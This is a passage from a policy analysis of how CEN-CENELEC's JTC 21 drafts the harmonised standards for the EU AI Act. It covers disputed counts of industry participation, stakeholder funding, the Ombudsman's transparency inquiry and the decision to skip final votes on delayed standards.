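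That would be an improvement on a bare declaration, because an authority could question the reasoning. It would also be expensive, because officials would have to read each case individually. Tartaro admits that this could cause bottlenecks and disagreements, but regards them as the real burden of regulating AI. A larger weakness is that a bad product can have good paperwork. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with substandard silicone for years while a notified body certified them from documents, without testing the implants. Inspectors would therefore sometimes need to run the software as well as read the written justification.

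Procedural standards therefore answer only the narrower part of Cantero Gamito and Marsden's objection. The company that sells a recruitment tool, rather than a committee of technical experts, will decide how many qualified people the tool may reject. The company has a weaker claim to decide this than the committee had, since it profits from a lenient limit and needs nobody else's agreement. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present form, the presumption of conformity will also mean that authorities have to show why a company's limit is too lax.

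Disclosure could reduce the problem without requiring a committee to choose a limit. Gornet and Maxwell support standards that give users, regulators and judges comparable information about fairness. If every provider had to publish selection and error rates by group, an employer could compare products and a regulator could spot the outliers. But applicants do not choose the software that sorts them, so their protection would still depend on an employer or an official deciding that a gap was too large.

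## Who writes the standards, and who can hold them to account?

JTC 21's draft leaves the limits on acceptable risk to providers, but the committee decides what providers must test, record and explain. Cantero Gamito and Marsden argue that societal groups have too little say in this work and that democratic oversight of it is weak. Their claim about societal groups is hard to check because CEN-CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members.

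### Two counts of the same committee

The most detailed public count of people working on JTC 21 is in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group's researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn and a few other online sources for anyone who mentioned their own work on JTC 21 or whom others described as taking part.

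| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire two months later, in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the size of each group, and the results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login.

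Both counts could be roughly right. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry because they may be speaking for clients they don't have to name. A self-employed consultant might well have chosen "independent" on the questionnaire. If seven of the 24 consultants did so, and the 29 people in the last row all came from outside industry, a narrow majority of the same 143 people would count as coming from outside industry.

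The count is also incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was 200, the researchers missed 57 people, and corporations and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants, unlike civil servants, can win business by advertising such work, so the count may overstate industry's share. The questionnaire may be biased in the opposite direction if people who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer it.

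The Commission has taken both positions. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and in February 2026 it cited the questionnaire but noted that it had no official statistics.

Neither count does much to weaken Cantero Gamito and Marsden's claim, because it is about societal groups. The questionnaire's majority combines four kinds of people, and a computer science professor or a ministry official does not necessarily represent rejected job applicants. The only separate figure for civil society is Corporate Europe Observatory's 9%. The Commission says this share is clearly higher than in other areas of product safety. That is probably true, but those areas rarely involve discrimination.

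### Votes, money and time

National delegations vote on drafts, so the number of experts also matters less than it seems. Each delegation takes its position from a national committee, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society held 4% of the seats on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one.

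A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to share a line manager. That story can't be verified, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company supporting each other from different national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed on, so their main chance to influence it was while the committee was still deciding.

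The Commission replies that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Both points are fair and justify a large role for industry, but they don't explain why one company should be able to be represented through several countries.

Groups with less money face more basic problems. National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents. A charity that can spare someone for only one day a month is also unlikely to help write the standards. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five did the writing.

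EU law is meant to correct this imbalance through four funded stakeholder organisations, which can take part but cannot vote. The grants in the table are annual averages and cover all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
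| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Appears to follow the work without joining technical discussions |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

These roles are substantial. SBS leads the group that produced EN 18286 and the draft on risk management, two of the most important texts for the AI Act. But SBS represents businesses, some of which sell AI, and its interest in cheap compliance may conflict with consumers' interest in thorough testing. ETUC has the smallest grant, although AI in recruitment and management directly affects the workers it represents. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, said that attending meetings while also collecting members' feedback was a full-time job.

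The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law found that EU money mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be true because a grant can cover the meetings an organisation attends but not the ones it had to miss. Larger grants would fix only some of the obstacles listed in the evaluation, which also include long procedures, a lack of skills and the way standards bodies govern themselves.

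Other civil society groups take part without this status. They include Algorithm Audit, 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

### Standards from elsewhere

Some of the most important drafting happens before JTC 21 starts work. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled texts from ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those texts, and six were corporate representatives. ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the four funded organisations, and Dornier said they would have to double their resources to take part there.

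A company that sells worldwide has good reason to want one international standard. It may also prefer the content of the international standards. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees said that lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC texts as recommendations, whereas a European standard needs binding requirements to support a presumption of conformity.

The two approaches clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission eventually ruled out. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling on purpose but offered no proof. JTC 21 ended up writing its own standard.

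By some accounts, the Commission had already tried to limit foreign influence when it left ETSI, the European organisation that specialises in digital and telecoms standards, out of its request. Companies can join ETSI directly, and the Commission reportedly thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. Cantero Gamito wrote separately about the exclusion, which is relevant to the argument she makes with Marsden because it is a rare case of public officials choosing who writes the rules.

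It probably had a modest effect. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives Corporate Europe Observatory found on JTC 21 worked for US companies, and four worked for Huawei. These companies joined through national bodies. Publishing the names of members' employers would make such influence visible wherever the work took place.

### A complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. In July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

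The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN-CENELEC would face technical questions and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights. That is close to Cantero Gamito and Marsden's premise. Anjinho also noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what standards organisations produce and how, which she found hard to reconcile with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

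The first is James Elliott Construction (2016), which began as an Irish dispute over defective stone in a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. One reason was that the Commission supervises the process, and the judges referred to "detailed monitoring". They did not specify how detailed it must be, or whether it extends to who sits on the committee. They also did not have to consider whether the public may see drafts or minutes.

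The second ruling, Public.Resource.Org, came in March 2024, after two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for several standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should have free access to the law. By this reasoning, anyone can ask for EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it. But the case concerned finished standards that already had legal effects.

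The Commission relied on that limit when it replied to Anjinho in February 2026. It argued that a draft is not EU law because it produces no presumption of conformity, and that the minutes of the meetings where experts discuss the draft are not EU law either. The ruling therefore creates no public interest in releasing them, according to the Commission. It concluded that it must refuse, since release would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

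This argument is right that if a draft is not law, campaigners cannot demand it on the ground that citizens must be able to read the law. But its conclusion goes too far, because they might have another ground, such as the effect of the standards on fundamental rights. Anjinho pointed out in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Timing also matters, because once a standard becomes law, it is too late to influence the first version.

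The Commission also said it did not hold the documents. CEN-CENELEC's platform does not show experts' employers, only the national body that appointed each person. Although the Commission did not receive agendas and minutes directly, five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of the refusal but did not.

The Commission spoke more openly about its wider role than it had a year earlier. It accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and gave evidence of it. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, CEN-CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on who takes part, and Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission also listed steps it had taken since the James Elliott ruling of 2016, including its handbook on standardisation, but the edition it cited dates from 2015.

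The Commission rejected applying the rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify hiding them. The Commission added that disclosure might affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which depends partly on selling standards. Publishing drafts could reduce sales, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of names and employers would. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish information about who sits on their AI committees.

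The secrecy is also slightly less strict than its critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a rule against revealing other participants' identity or affiliation. The Commission quotes a longer version, which applies when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and which lets participants consent to being named. CEN-CENELEC also point to a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The November 2025 issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave the dates of the next full meeting and promised a report on its outcomes. Readers can learn from these sources what the committee decided, but probably not which companies argued for it.

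Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She said the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, would review the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the organisations more open, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, her office headlined its announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

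The decision is evidence against a strong version of Cantero Gamito and Marsden's complaint, that nobody supervises the standards bodies. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that this supervision is undemocratic, because Anjinho was judging whether the Commission had done its job properly under the existing system. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions.

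### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025, while the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the public enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standards without a formal vote, removing one of the process's own checks.

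When CEN-CENELEC skip the vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability group notices that the accuracy standard has no test for speech recognition software used by people who stammer. Even if the committee agreed, the first version would still appear without the test. If the Commission cited that version, providers who followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity until a better one replaced it.

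Delay also has drawbacks, and late standards have already helped to postpone the high-risk rules. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, and a positive enquiry suggests that national members broadly support the text. CEN-CENELEC also consulted the funded stakeholder organisations about the change. Dropping the vote is a defensible compromise when the comments are minor, but it is much harder to defend when they point out a serious gap in the protection of rights. CEN-CENELEC could have kept the vote for standards that attracted such comments.

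Small drafting groups also favour people who can work on a text nearly full time. An outsider who comments when the draft is almost complete has less influence than someone who helped write it, even if the enquiry is open to everyone.

### The limits of a veto

With fewer checks inside CEN-CENELEC, more depends on the Commission. It has considerable power because it decides which standards to cite, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it is willing to refuse one. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard, but only after it has been cited, and the Commission makes the final decision on whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

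The Commission could intervene more, but this might reduce the value of standards. The Commission describes standardisation as a private, consensus-based activity and says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Experts would have little reason to spend years negotiating a text that officials then rewrote. The result would amount to common specifications, but without any public official having to take responsibility for them.

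A veto is also difficult to use close to a deadline. If the Commission rejected the risk management standard in November 2027, providers would have no such standard when the Annex III duties began the following month, so officials might cite a mediocre one because they had nothing better.

This concern about interference applies much more to the content of standards than to the process of writing them. If the Commission required CEN-CENELEC to publish every expert's employer, or to limit how many people one company could send, it would not change any technical clause.

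BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for amending Regulation 1025/2012 to bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. BEUC, a campaign group, also wants product laws to contain enough substance to leave standards organisations little room for interpretation. For the AI Act, this would mean that legislators have to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, which they avoided doing in the original Act. The Commission published its evaluation of the regulation in June 2025, but this did not change the rules.

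The Commission may be able to make standard-setting more open without a new law. Under its current request, CEN-CENELEC must already report on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. If the Commission extends or replaces the request when it expires in February, it could ask CEN-CENELEC to publish those reports and to name experts' employers and consultants' clients. CEN-CENELEC could refuse, but they receive EU funding, which gives the Commission some leverage.
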